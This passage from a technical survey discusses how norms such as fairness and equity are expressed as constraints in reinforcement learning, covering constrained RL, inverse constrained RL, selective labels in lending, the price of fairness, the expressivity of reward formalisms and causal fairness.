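Even a specific law leaves the designer a lot to decide. Spanish regulations set a minimum objective of 100 litres of water per inhabitant per day. In *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024) simulate a drought in which one tanker truck supplies four villages with 25, 260, 1,000 and 1,050 inhabitants. They measure equity in the water available to each person as 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount. Their constraint is that equity should stay at or above 0.7 after every move of the truck.

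This measure ignores the total amount of water. If everyone had 10 litres, equity would be 1, although the law requires 100. The index also counts people rather than villages, so if the 25 people in the smallest village had no water and everyone else had equal amounts, equity would still be $1 - 25/2335$, or 0.99. At a threshold of 0.7, up to 30% of the population could have no water. A minimum amount per person in each village, like the repair crew's floors, would prevent both problems.

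The time window mattered most in the simulation. A strict policy, which always made the move that immediately left people most equal, had an average equity of 0.71. It never visited the smallest village, where even the smallest delivery of 15,000 litres would have given each inhabitant 600 litres. A relaxed policy could make any move whose immediate result was within 0.1 of the best available, and it learned which of these moves gave better results later. Its average was 0.84. Adding the 0.7 limit during training reduced this to 0.81, but the policy stayed above the limit throughout the test run, while the strict policy fell below it many times.

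### Stating how often something may happen

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) lets designers set constraints by saying how often a behaviour may occur. This is easier to judge than a threshold for a Gini index, since few people could say whether 0.7 is right. In one of the paper's video game tasks, a character must reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time.

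They first tried to achieve this with fixed penalties, testing every combination of seven weights per requirement:

| Requirements | Combinations tried | Combinations that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

They then replaced the penalties with limits on the share of time the character spends on each unwanted behaviour. A designer who wants the character to spend at most 1% of its time in lava sets that limit to 0.01, and the training algorithm uses Lagrange multipliers to find the weights.

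With five constraints, the character satisfied all five but failed to reach its goal. The method scales the weights on the reward and the constraints to add up to 1, so five unmet constraints with a weight of 0.19 each leave only 0.05 for the reward. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a constraint that the character must reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and using that constraint's weight for the reward whenever it was larger than the reward's own. The character then reached its goal and met the other constraints. The approach also worked with four behavioural constraints in a larger game world, where training took up to 50 million steps.

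A bank that meets its fairness constraints by refusing everyone is in a similar position, and a required number of loans could serve as the success constraint. Roy and colleagues' approach suits norms about events that a program can recognise as they happen, such as leaving a complaint unanswered for a week. It suits parity less well, because a gap between two groups' approval rates does not occur at any single step.

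### Inferring a norm from behaviour

People follow many norms that they would struggle to write down. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer such norms from demonstrations. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that can cross a river by either of two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. An agent that sees experts always take the longer route can conclude that the lower bridge is off limits, without knowing why.

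The method assumes that the reward is known and that demonstrators usually prefer trajectories with more of it. Let $C$ be the set of forbidden state–action pairs. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $r(\tau)$ is

$$p(\tau \mid C) = \begin{cases} e^{\beta r(\tau)} / Z_C & \text{if } \tau \text{ avoids everything in } C, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrators pursue reward, and $Z_C$ makes the probabilities of all permitted trajectories add up to 1. The method looks for the $C$ that makes the demonstrations most probable.

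Suppose the short route earns 10, the long route earns 9 and $\beta = 1$. If both routes are allowed, a demonstrator takes the long one 27% of the time, so the chance that ten demonstrators all take it is about two in a million. If the short route is forbidden, all ten are certain to take the long one, so a ban explains their choices far better.

Anwar and colleagues add a penalty that favours fewer constraints, because forbidding everything the demonstrators did not do would explain their behaviour just as well. In large problems, a neural network scores how likely each action is to be permitted. Training alternates between finding a good policy under the current scores and lowering the scores of actions that this policy takes but the demonstrators don't. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot learned not to move too far backwards. The constraint also worked for a different robot and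 for one with two legs disabled. Two rival methods learned constraints too broad for these robots to do their tasks properly.

The demonstrations still do not determine the norm. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem ill-posed because different constraints can explain the same behaviour equally well. The experts' detour fits a ban on the whole lower bridge, on its middle plank, or on the path leading to it. Preferring the smallest constraint selects one of these, but the real norm may be broader. Some methods therefore keep several candidates. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recovers a set of cost functions that fit the demonstrations, and *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Bayesian methods that estimate how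 probable each constraint is.

The evidence for a constraint is reward that the demonstrators passed up. If a policy earns more than they did, it must break a rule they were following. A policy that earns less provides no evidence of a constraint, so a norm that never required the demonstrators to give up reward cannot be inferred from their behaviour.

Anwar and colleagues' method evaluates one state and action at a time, so it could learn a fairness norm about approval gaps only if the state already included the counters needed to track them. *ILCL* (2025) goes further by learning temporal logic constraints from demonstrations.

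### When the demonstrators were unfair

These methods assume that the demonstrators obeyed the norm, and recent work keeps that assumption. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) need no examples of violations. They generate behaviour that is close to the demonstrations but would have earned more reward, and treat it as evidence of what the constraint forbids. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) balances caution against reward, but also starts from demonstrations of safe behaviour.

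A bank's lending records may violate the norm they are used to infer. Suppose the norm forbids rejecting a qualified applicant because of their group, and the loan officers did so once in a thousand decisions. Any set $C$ that includes this act gives the records zero probability, so the method cannot recover the norm. A neural network's scores are less absolute, but frequent violations would still train it to treat the act as permitted.

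The formula can also turn a prejudice into a rule. Suppose the officers regularly turned down applicants from group B who would have been profitable. The program is given profit as the bank's goal, and its data show the officers giving up profit for no apparent reason, just as the experts gave up the short route. By the formula, the most probable explanation is that lending to these applicants is forbidden.

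A learned constraint would also be harder to override than a learned penalty. Liu and colleagues compare the two with an example like the one above, in which the short route earns 10 and the long one 9. A penalty of 1.5 on the short route explains the detour as well as a ban does. But if the long route later earns only 8, the program takes the short one, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty, while a ban would still rule it out. That is useful if there is a lion on the bridge. But if the program has learned a ban on lending to group B, it will refuse those loans no matter how profitable they become.

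The closest experimental evidence concerns driving rather than discrimination. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines written norms, which are mandatory, with social norms that a neural network learns from data. The program has a "reputation" between 0 and 1 that falls when it departs from either kind of norm and recovers gradually. Positive rewards are multiplied by this reputation, so a car that drives badly receives little reward for a while even after it improves.

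In their test, a car had to cross a busy junction quickly. The written norms covered the speed limit, right of way and safe speeds, and the learned norms covered how drivers normally speed up and slow down.

| Norms | Time steps to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human drivers | 217–225 | Sometimes sped, but stopped at the junction |
| Written only | About 150 | Legal, but accelerated very abruptly |
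| Learned only | About 160 | Sped like the drivers and crossed without stopping |
| Both | About 225 | Close to the drivers' behaviour |

The car with only learned norms copied the drivers' speeding, as one would expect from flawed demonstrations. It also failed to stop, although the drivers did, because the reward for crossing quickly outweighed the loss of reputation and nothing marked this norm as more important than the others. The car with both kinds of norm did not differ significantly from the drivers ($p = 0.42$), although the drivers were simulated. The result also depended on how slowly the car regained its reputation. When this took 15 steps instead of 45, the car crossed in about 200 steps, faster than any of the drivers.

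Written norms correct the data only in the cases they cover. If loan officers mistreated applicants with a certain accent and the written rules mentioned only race, HAVA would learn the officers' habit as a social norm. It would then lower the program's reputation when the program treated those applicants well. Varys and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish antisocial behaviour from social behaviour if both are legal.

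### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even unbiased loan officers would leave incomplete records, because the bank never finds out which rejected applicants were qualified. This problem, known as selective labels, affects equal opportunity but not demographic parity, which can be measured from the decisions alone.

Suppose 100 people in each group would repay a loan, and the bank approves 80 of them in group A and 20 in group B. The equal opportunity gap, which is the difference in approval rates among people who would repay, is 60 percentage points. But the bank only observes repayment from people it approved, so if it uses only those records, it calculates an approval rate of 100% for both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that the gap measured among accepted applicants is always zero, however unfair the policy.

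The paper's remedy, SELLF, trains a second model to predict whether each rejected applicant would have repaid. These predictions can hide unfairness too. Suppose 40 applicants in group B would repay, and the bank approves 20 of them. The true approval rate among qualified applicants is 50%. If the model predicts repayment for only 5 of the 20 qualified applicants the bank rejected, the rate appears to be 20 out of 25, or 80%.

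SELLF therefore limits both the measured gap and an estimate of how far prediction errors could distort it. Each can be at most half the tolerance, so with a tolerance of 5 points the measured gap must stay below 2.5. The limits for equal opportunity are stricter. SELLF also encourages the bank to approve some applicants it would otherwise reject, to learn whether such applicants repay. The proof requires that every kind of applicant the bank now rejects had some chance of approval earlier.

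In the lending simulation, only SELLF and a method with access to the hidden outcomes brought the true gap within the tolerance of 0.05:

| Method | True gap in equal opportunity | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained only for reward | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| Xu and colleagues' method (ELBERT) | 0.30 | 1,630 |
| Yu and colleagues' method, given the hidden outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 |
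| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |

The reward figures appear to include the 1,000 units that every lender started with. If so, SELLF gained about 250 and PPO about 625, which means fairness reduced the gain by a much larger proportion than the table suggests. A variant of SELLF that always rejected the riskiest applicants gained about 325 and still had a gap of only 0.05.

Results from the other two tests, which used different fairness measures, were less clear. In a simulation of bail decisions, SELLF reduced the gap to 0.05, compared with 0.09 for PPO. In a simulation of school admissions, no method met the tolerance, and SELLF's gap of 0.12 was only slightly below PPO's 0.15. All three simulations took their starting populations from real data but used simple invented rules for how people change.

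The borrowers also bear some of the cost of exploration, because those who default end up with lower scores.

### When the constraints cannot all be met

A designer may also set a constraint that is impossible to satisfy. Roy and colleagues tested this deliberately by requiring that a character never touch the ground. The multiplier, which sets the constraint's weight, kept growing until training collapsed. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 kept training stable, so the character could still learn once they replaced the constraint with a feasible one.

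In the drought simulation, villages can start out so unequal that no single move raises equity to the limit of 0.7. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore count the steps spent below the limit and train the program to reduce them. Across 1,000 random starting points, this program was below the limit about 5.6% of the time, while a program trained without the limit was below it only 3.65% of the time. The result reversed when both programs could choose only moves whose immediate result was within 0.01 of the most equal one available. The first program was then below the limit 3.56% of the time, and the other at least 18%. Training with the limit therefore helped mainly when the program's moves were tightly restricted afterward.

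HAVA ranks written norms above learned ones, whereas counting violations treats all violations alike. If no action satisfies both kinds of norm, the program follows the written norms and its reputation falls. This ranking doesn't help when two written norms conflict, so somebody still has to choose between them, as with the hospital robot's alarms in the section on temporal logic.

### What a tighter limit costs

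Whoever sets a threshold will want to know its price. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, study a lender whose decisions change people's credit scores. Their norm is that the gap between the groups' average scores, after the lender's decisions have taken effect, must be at most $\alpha$. The price of fairness is the share of profit that the lender loses by complying, in the worst case:

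$$\text{PoF} = \max_I \left(1 - \frac{\text{best profit under the limit in case } I}{\text{best profit without it in case } I}\right).$$

They prove that in a single round this price can approach 100% as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, even if the groups are almost identical. Suppose everyone in group B and 99% of group A have such low scores that a loan would lose money and probably lower the borrower's score further. The other 1% of group A are good borrowers. All the profit comes from lending to them, but those loans raise A's average score and widen the gap between the groups. If the limit equals the existing gap, which is tiny, and the lender refuses to make harmful loans, it can't lend to anyone.

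Over many rounds, the lender can instead lend to everyone whose score should rise as a result, including people on whom it loses money at first. These borrowers become profitable as their scores approach the maximum. If the lender loses 5 a year on a borrower for ten years and then earns 10 a year, it breaks even after 15 years. Jabbari and Wang prove that under such a policy, the price of fairness becomes small over a long enough period, and they describe the early losses as an investment.

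The main version of the result relies on strong assumptions: borrowers in the investment group rarely default, their risk of default falls by at least two thirds with each step up in score, and people with the highest score always repay. The limit $\alpha$ must also be loose enough to allow for people whom a loan would probably harm, since the policy never lends to them and their scores never improve. The long-term result therefore does not show that an arbitrarily tight limit eventually costs little.

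In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, the investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than three alternatives, including one that maximised immediate profit. This held even though the simulation broke the assumption about how quickly the risk of default falls. But if the investment policy earns the most, a lender that plans far enough ahead would choose it without any fairness constraint. The price in the single-round case is then partly due to short-sightedness, and a regulator might achieve more by helping lenders to bear the early losses than by tightening the limit.

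## Which norms can be written as constraints and which cannot

A norm must be written as a limit before a regulator can ask what would be lost by imposing it. Whether it can be written that way depends largely on what an inspector would need to know to check it. An inspector can check some norms from the present state alone, but can't check others even with a complete record of every decision.

| What the inspector must know | Example of a norm | Test | Usual way to enforce it |
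|---|---|---|---|
| The present state | The bank's reserves never fall below 8% of its loans | Check the reserves after each decision | A barrier, or a filter on actions |
| One run, with finite memory | The bank answers every complaint within 30 days | Keep a clock for each open complaint | Clocks or counters in the state, with a shield |
| A linear average over runs | A district gets at least a quarter of the repair crew's visits on average | Count visits over many runs | CMDP |
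| A ratio of averages | The bank approves the same share of qualified applicants in each group | Divide approvals by qualified applicants, then compare groups | One band for every group's rate, or a penalty on the gap |
| Two runs side by side | Applicants with identical files get the same decision | Submit one file in two separate runs | Allow only policies that depend on the file alone and never randomise |
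| What would have happened otherwise | A borrower's group does not affect how much their finances improve | Estimate the improvement with group membership changed | A causal model, then a limit or penalty |
| The reasons for a decision | The bank rejects nobody out of prejudice | Examine how the program reached its decision | No complete method |

A norm such as "treat men and women alike" can belong in several rows, depending on how the designer makes it precise. A designer can also move a norm to an easier row. Suppose reserves must stay above the floor in at least 95% of runs. If the state records whether reserves have already fallen below the floor, the designer can assign a cost of 1 to the first breach only. The expected cost then equals the probability of a breach, so an ordinary CMDP budget of 0.05 is enough. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour,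 Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives algorithms for finding one policy that meets several such limits, each with its own required probability.

### A norm that no single reward can express

The first section gave examples in which no penalty weight produced the right policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, because training seldom finds the best policy and so the order of the others matters too. If the designer only wants one particular deterministic policy to rank first, some reward always works.

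Under the stricter standard, a single reward can replace several only when the objective is a weighted sum of them. "Maximise profit, subject to a floor on fairness" is not a weighted sum, so a single reward cannot replace profit and fairness except in the trivial cases where every policy meets the floor, no policy exceeds it, or profit and fairness rank all policies identically.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample small enough to check by hand, in which two decisions must differ. Swapping the action labels for one of the decisions turns this requirement into a fairness norm that the two decisions must be the same.

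Suppose a bank's applicants alternate between groups A and B, and the first is equally likely to come from either. The bank sees only each applicant's group, so a deterministic policy consists of one decision for A and one for B. If the norm is to treat both groups alike, approving both and rejecting both are equally good, while approving only A and approving only B are equally bad.

At every step the applicant is equally likely to come from either group, so a policy's expected total is proportional to the sum of its two rewards. If approving both is better than approving only A, then

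$$r(A,\text{yes}) + r(B,\text{yes}) > r(A,\text{yes}) + r(B,\text{no}), \quad\text{so}\quad r(B,\text{yes}) > r(B,\text{no}).$$

If rejecting both is better than approving only B, then

$$r(A,\text{no}) + r(B,\text{no}) > r(A,\text{no}) + r(B,\text{yes}), \quad\text{so}\quad r(B,\text{no}) > r(B,\text{yes}).$$

These two conclusions contradict each other, so no such reward exists. The norm is about whether the decisions match, which a reward assigned to each decision separately cannot capture.

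The bank can work around this in three ways. It can remember its last decision and earn a reward for repeating it. It can use a temporal logic formula that requires an approval after every approval and a rejection after every rejection. It can also score +1 for approving A and −1 for approving B, and minimise the absolute value of the expected total.

### What limits on averages can single out

A CMDP can also handle this norm by limiting both the gap and its negative. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives an exact test for when this approach works. Given a finite list of permitted policies and a finite list of forbidden ones, some set of lower bounds on expected total rewards separates them if and only if no forbidden policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of the permitted policies' measures. A single lower bound is enough only if no weighted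 average of the permitted policies' measures equals a weighted average of the forbidden policies' measures.

In the example, an equal mixture of "approve both" and "reject both" gives each combination of group and decision a quarter of the steps, and so does an equal mixture of the two forbidden policies. A single floor therefore cannot separate the permitted policies from the forbidden ones. Two floors can, because neither forbidden policy is a mixture of the permitted ones. Miura proves that deterministic policies can always be separated in this way, provided no permitted policy has the same occupancy measure as a forbidden one.

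Randomised policies are harder to exclude. Any set of CMDP limits that permits both "approve both" and "reject both" must also permit approving each applicant with probability one half. A CMDP therefore cannot require consistency and still let the bank choose which consistent rule to follow. The randomised policy also has the same occupancy measure as the coin-tossing bank of the first section, so a CMDP must permit both or neither.

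For some norms, working with averages is an advantage. Suppose two equally ill patients need the only free bed, and the hospital believes it should give them equal chances. If the two outcomes are equally good, any method that scores each run and averages the scores gives a coin toss the same score as giving the bed to the first patient. A CMDP can require the two chances to be equal without scoring the outcomes differently.

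A parallel result in decision theory, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, is that preferences between lotteries can be represented by an average score if and only if they satisfy certain axioms. One of these, independence, is that mixing two lotteries in the same proportion with a third should not change which of them is preferred. Subramani and colleagues point out that when only finitely many runs are possible, any ranking that no average score can reproduce must violate independence or another axiom, continuity. They leave open whether that makes such objectives unreasonable. In the hospital bed example, the case for equal chances seems at least as strong as the case for independence.

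### Comparing 17 ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms, including ordinary rewards, temporal logic and functions of several expected returns. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They settle all 289 ordered pairs and conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise. Their proofs show what each kind of objective misses:

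| Form of objective | Something it cannot express |
|---|---|
| Discounted reward | Any chance of breaking a rule at each step, however small, is as bad as breaking it at once |
| Long-run average reward | A difference between policies that behave differently only at the start |
| Linear temporal logic | A ranking of three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
| A score for each run, averaged | An outcome should have at least a 50% chance, and a higher chance is no better |
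| A function of several expected returns | A difference between policies that diverge only in situations that never arise |

In the earlier examples, a repair crew could neglect a district throughout its first year without violating a constraint on the long-run average, and the hospital robot's duty to leave the isolation room needed penalties partly because of the limit on temporal logic.

Discounted rewards and temporal logic differ most on small risks. Suppose a robot has a one in 10,000 chance of entering the room at each step of an endless run. It will eventually enter with probability 1, so its probability of satisfying "never enter" is zero, the same as for a robot that walks straight in. With a cost of 1 for the first entry and a discount factor of 0.99, its expected discounted cost is about 0.01, compared with 1 for the other robot. The discounted measure is more useful for comparing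 two imperfect robots, but it can make a violation that is bound to happen look negligible.

Objectives built from several expected returns are near the top of the ordering. With enough reward functions, they can express any objective that assigns a number to an occupancy measure. A CMDP belongs to this family because a suitable function of the returns can rank every policy within budget above every policy that exceeds it. But expressing all of these objectives may require a separate reward function for every possible transition, or 20,000 reward functions for an environment with 100 states and two actions.

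Under a strict priority, such as the one Alcaraz's taxi follows, avoiding violations comes before earning reward. Subramani and colleagues prove that when violations and reward can both vary continuously, no function that gives each policy a single number can reproduce this ranking. Each level of violations would need its own interval of scores, with no overlap between intervals. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, but there are more levels of violations than fractions.

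The comparison covers only stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone. When policies can also use the past, a reward with memory can distinguish two policies that have the same occupancy measure, so the ordering of the formalisms changes. Subramani and colleagues did not study how hard each formalism is to optimise, though they suspect the most expressive ones are intractable in general.

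A task that no single reward can express may still be learnable. Skalse and Abate point out that special algorithms already exist for many such tasks. If an objective is a smooth function of several expected rewards, a program can follow its gradient directly. Xu and colleagues did much the same for the squared gap between two approval rates.

### Never favouring the worse option while learning

Some norms can be written in one line but are extremely expensive to obey while a program is still learning. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in a paper that shares the title *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* with Reuel and Ma's survey, study a norm for decisions such as hiring. The program must never give an action a higher probability than another action that is at least as good in the long run:

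$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(a \mid s,h) \ge \Pr(a' \mid s,h).$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $h$ is everything the program has observed so far. The condition must hold throughout learning, with high probability. It requires actions of equal value to have equal probabilities.

Some optimal policy always satisfies this norm, so a program that had all the values could comply without losing any reward. Complying is harder for a learning program, which does not have them. Jabbari and colleagues show this with a row of $n$ states. The action "right" moves one state along, and "left" returns to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give either 0.5 or 1.

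If the last state gives a reward of 0.5, left and right are equally good everywhere, so the program must choose between them with equal probability. It cannot rule out that reward until it reaches the last state, so it must keep choosing at random until it goes right $n-1$ times in a row. This takes $2^n - 2$ steps on average, which is 1,022 steps for ten states and more than a billion for thirty. Without the norm, a program could reach the last state in 9 or 29 steps.

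In hiring, the last state might be a more productive workforce that a firm would reach only after several rounds of recruiting people from unfamiliar backgrounds. The norm prevents the firm from favouring those applicants just to find out whether hiring them would make its workforce more productive.

Jabbari and colleagues relax the norm in two ways. If the program may favour a worse action by a small margin of probability, the learning time is still exponential in the number of states. If it may favour an action that is only slightly worse, the time is polynomial in the number of states but still exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$, and they prove that this exponential dependence is unavoidable. With two actions, $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$ is about a million for a discount factor of 0.95 and about $10^{30}$ for 0.99, so a program that plans far ahead may still be unable to learn in any practical amount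 of time.

They argue that the norm should apply during learning because the applicants turned away then are real people, and because exempting even a few decisions could permit discrimination against a small group. As with the repair crew, this argument applies only when the program learns on the job, not in a simulator.

### What a causal model makes enforceable

Causal norms concern a situation that nobody observes, such as how the same borrower would have fared as a member of another group. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, propose one called qualification gain parity. Let $g(x,x')$ be the improvement when a borrower's finances change from $x$ to $x'$. For policy $\pi$ and group $s$, define

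$$V_s(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t g(x_t,x_{t+1}) \;\Big|\; do(\pi, s)\Big].$$

The notation $do(\pi, s)$ means that the bank uses policy $\pi$ and a hypothetical intervention sets the borrower's group to $s$. Parity requires $V_A(\pi) = V_B(\pi)$.

No lender can carry out this intervention, so Lear and Zhang assume that nothing outside the model influences both group membership and finances. Under this assumption, the average gain the bank observes in group A equals the average gain people would have had if the intervention had put them in A. Both groups' average gains can then be written as expected totals of per-step amounts, so a CMDP could limit the difference between them.

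The result is reliable only if the assumption holds. Suppose a region's history explains both why many members of group B live there and why its employers are closing. The calculation would then attribute the effect of the closures to group membership.

Lear and Zhang use a squared penalty instead of a limit. In three versions of the lending simulator, the penalty produced smaller gaps in qualification gain than ordinary PPO and two other fairness methods did, and profits were fairly competitive.

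They also divide the gap according to its source, by comparing the bank's policy with one that never lends. The figures below are invented to show how this works:

| Average improvement in credit score | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have happened without any loans | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Direct effect of loans | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Delayed effect, because earlier loans changed people's finances | 3 | 1 | 2 |
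| Total | 30 | 14 | 16 |

The penalty applies to the total, so the bank would have to make up for the four points that its loans did not cause. A regulator who holds the bank responsible only for its own effects would limit only the other 12 points. The causal model makes either rule possible but does not determine which is fairer.

A simulator makes counterfactuals much easier to check. In *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train agents in a game where a "sensitive attribute" makes some of them move more slowly. For one of their fairness measures, they compare each agent's reward with its counterpart's in a copy of the game where the agents with and without the attribute swap places. Penalising the difference made the policies fairer but reduced rewards. The comparison is possible because the designers specified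 exactly what the attribute does, whereas a bank has no such specification of how belonging to another group would have changed an applicant's life.

Some related norms concern what people could do, whether or not they ever do it, such as "a rejected applicant must always have some way to qualify later". Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. In one known environment, a designer can list the states from which an applicant could never qualify and forbid them, which gives an ordinary state constraint. But they prove that no single reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task does not depend on the environment. The designer therefore needs a model of how applicants' circumstances change, and has to redo the list for any environment where they change differently.

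### Whether a constraint is still a norm

Even if a program meets every limit, philosophers can ask whether it follows the norm or merely behaves as the norm requires. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) approach this question through metanormative theory, which studies what morality, law, self-interest and other sources of standards have in common.

One argument against expressing norms as rewards is that "right" and "forbidden" do not come in degrees, while rewards do, so a reward signal cannot represent "forbidden". It could represent how good an action is, or how strong the reasons for it are, but a single number cannot distinguish between different kinds of reason, such as a promise to a friend and a danger to a child.

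Knoks and Slavkovik object to mixing moral penalties with the rewards for a task. One of their examples is a Pac-Man program that other researchers trained to behave ethically by not eating ghosts. The rewards for its supposedly ethical policy included a penalty of 0.97 for eating ghosts, but also a bonus of 0.55 for clearing the maze. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that nothing in this design separates morality from success in the game. They prefer a separate reward for each value, but they criticise ranking those values in a fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a dinner appointment, but in another situation keeping a promise might matter more than someone's welfare.

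A CMDP meets part of this standard. The norm has its own cost, separate from the reward, and a policy either stays within the budget or does not. But a budget above zero does not express a prohibition well. If a bank may wrongly reject five people a year, the constraint does not forbid any one of those five rejections, although each wrongs somebody. State constraints and shields, which rule out particular acts, are closer to what people usually mean by "forbidden".

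None of these techniques captures the reasons behind a decision. Knoks and Slavkovik compare someone who donates to a medical charity because people are dying with someone who donates because most doctors have brown eyes. Both do the same thing, but only the first is responding to what matters. A bank might reject an applicant because of low income or because of prejudice, and its record of decisions could look the same either way. It might also have a policy of refusing everyone from a group whose members never apply. No objective built from expected returns can distinguish this bank from one without the policy. An auditor could detect the policy with a test application, but only if they thought to test that group.

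Engineers can answer that compliance is what protects people. An applicant who gets a fair decision is no worse off if the program had no moral reasons for it. Knoks and Slavkovik note that researchers who study groups of interacting programs often call behaviour moral insofar as it complies with a given set of norms, which at least provides a clear criterion. Knoks and Slavkovik also say that their own criterion should not be decisive. With a Lagrange multiplier, training does weigh violations against reward, but anyone can check whether the finished policy stays within its limit.

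This reply is convincing when the checks cover the situations the program will meet. In new situations, the reason for compliance matters. A policy may have complied only because breaking the rule never increased its reward during training, and it may stop complying when breaking the rule does increase its reward. A shield with an explicit rule will keep enforcing it as long as the shield detects the relevant facts.

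### Whether fairness has one correct formula

Two reasonable fairness formulas can conflict even when everyone agrees about the facts. Lear and Zhang compare their parity norm with benefit fairness, which requires people who would gain equally from a loan to have equal chances of getting one, whatever their group. Suppose a loan would raise credit scores by 10 points for half of group A but only a tenth of group B, and by 2 points for all other applicants.

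If the bank approves 80% of people who would gain 10 points and 20% of those who would gain 2, it satisfies benefit fairness. The average direct gain is then 4.2 points per applicant in A and 1.16 in B. To equalise these averages, the bank would normally have to favour applicants from B over applicants from A who would gain just as much.

Lear and Zhang call the two goals incompatible when the groups differ in this way. Their claim is slightly too strong, but the exceptions are unattractive. In this example, the bank can satisfy both goals by approving nobody, or by making people who would gain 2 points five times as likely to get a loan as people who would gain 10.

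One response is that a formula need not define fairness completely. Jabbari and colleagues describe their norm as necessary for fairness but not sufficient. It permits a firm to favour group A whenever A's applicants are better and to choose at random whenever B's are better. A designer could treat other formulas as necessary but not sufficient too, and impose several together, each ruling out a recognisable kind of unfairness. This works unless two of the formulas conflict, in which case at least one is not necessary for fairness and someone has to decide which.

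People can agree on a constraint without agreeing on a theory of fairness. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that a utilitarian and a Kantian can both conclude that donating to the charity is right, the utilitarian because of the consequences and the Kantian out of respect for human dignity. A lender and a civil rights group might likewise agree, for different reasons, that an applicant's sex should not affect a loan decision. They are less likely to agree about the loans worth 10 points and 2 points, because there the choice of formula determines which applicants the bank turns down.
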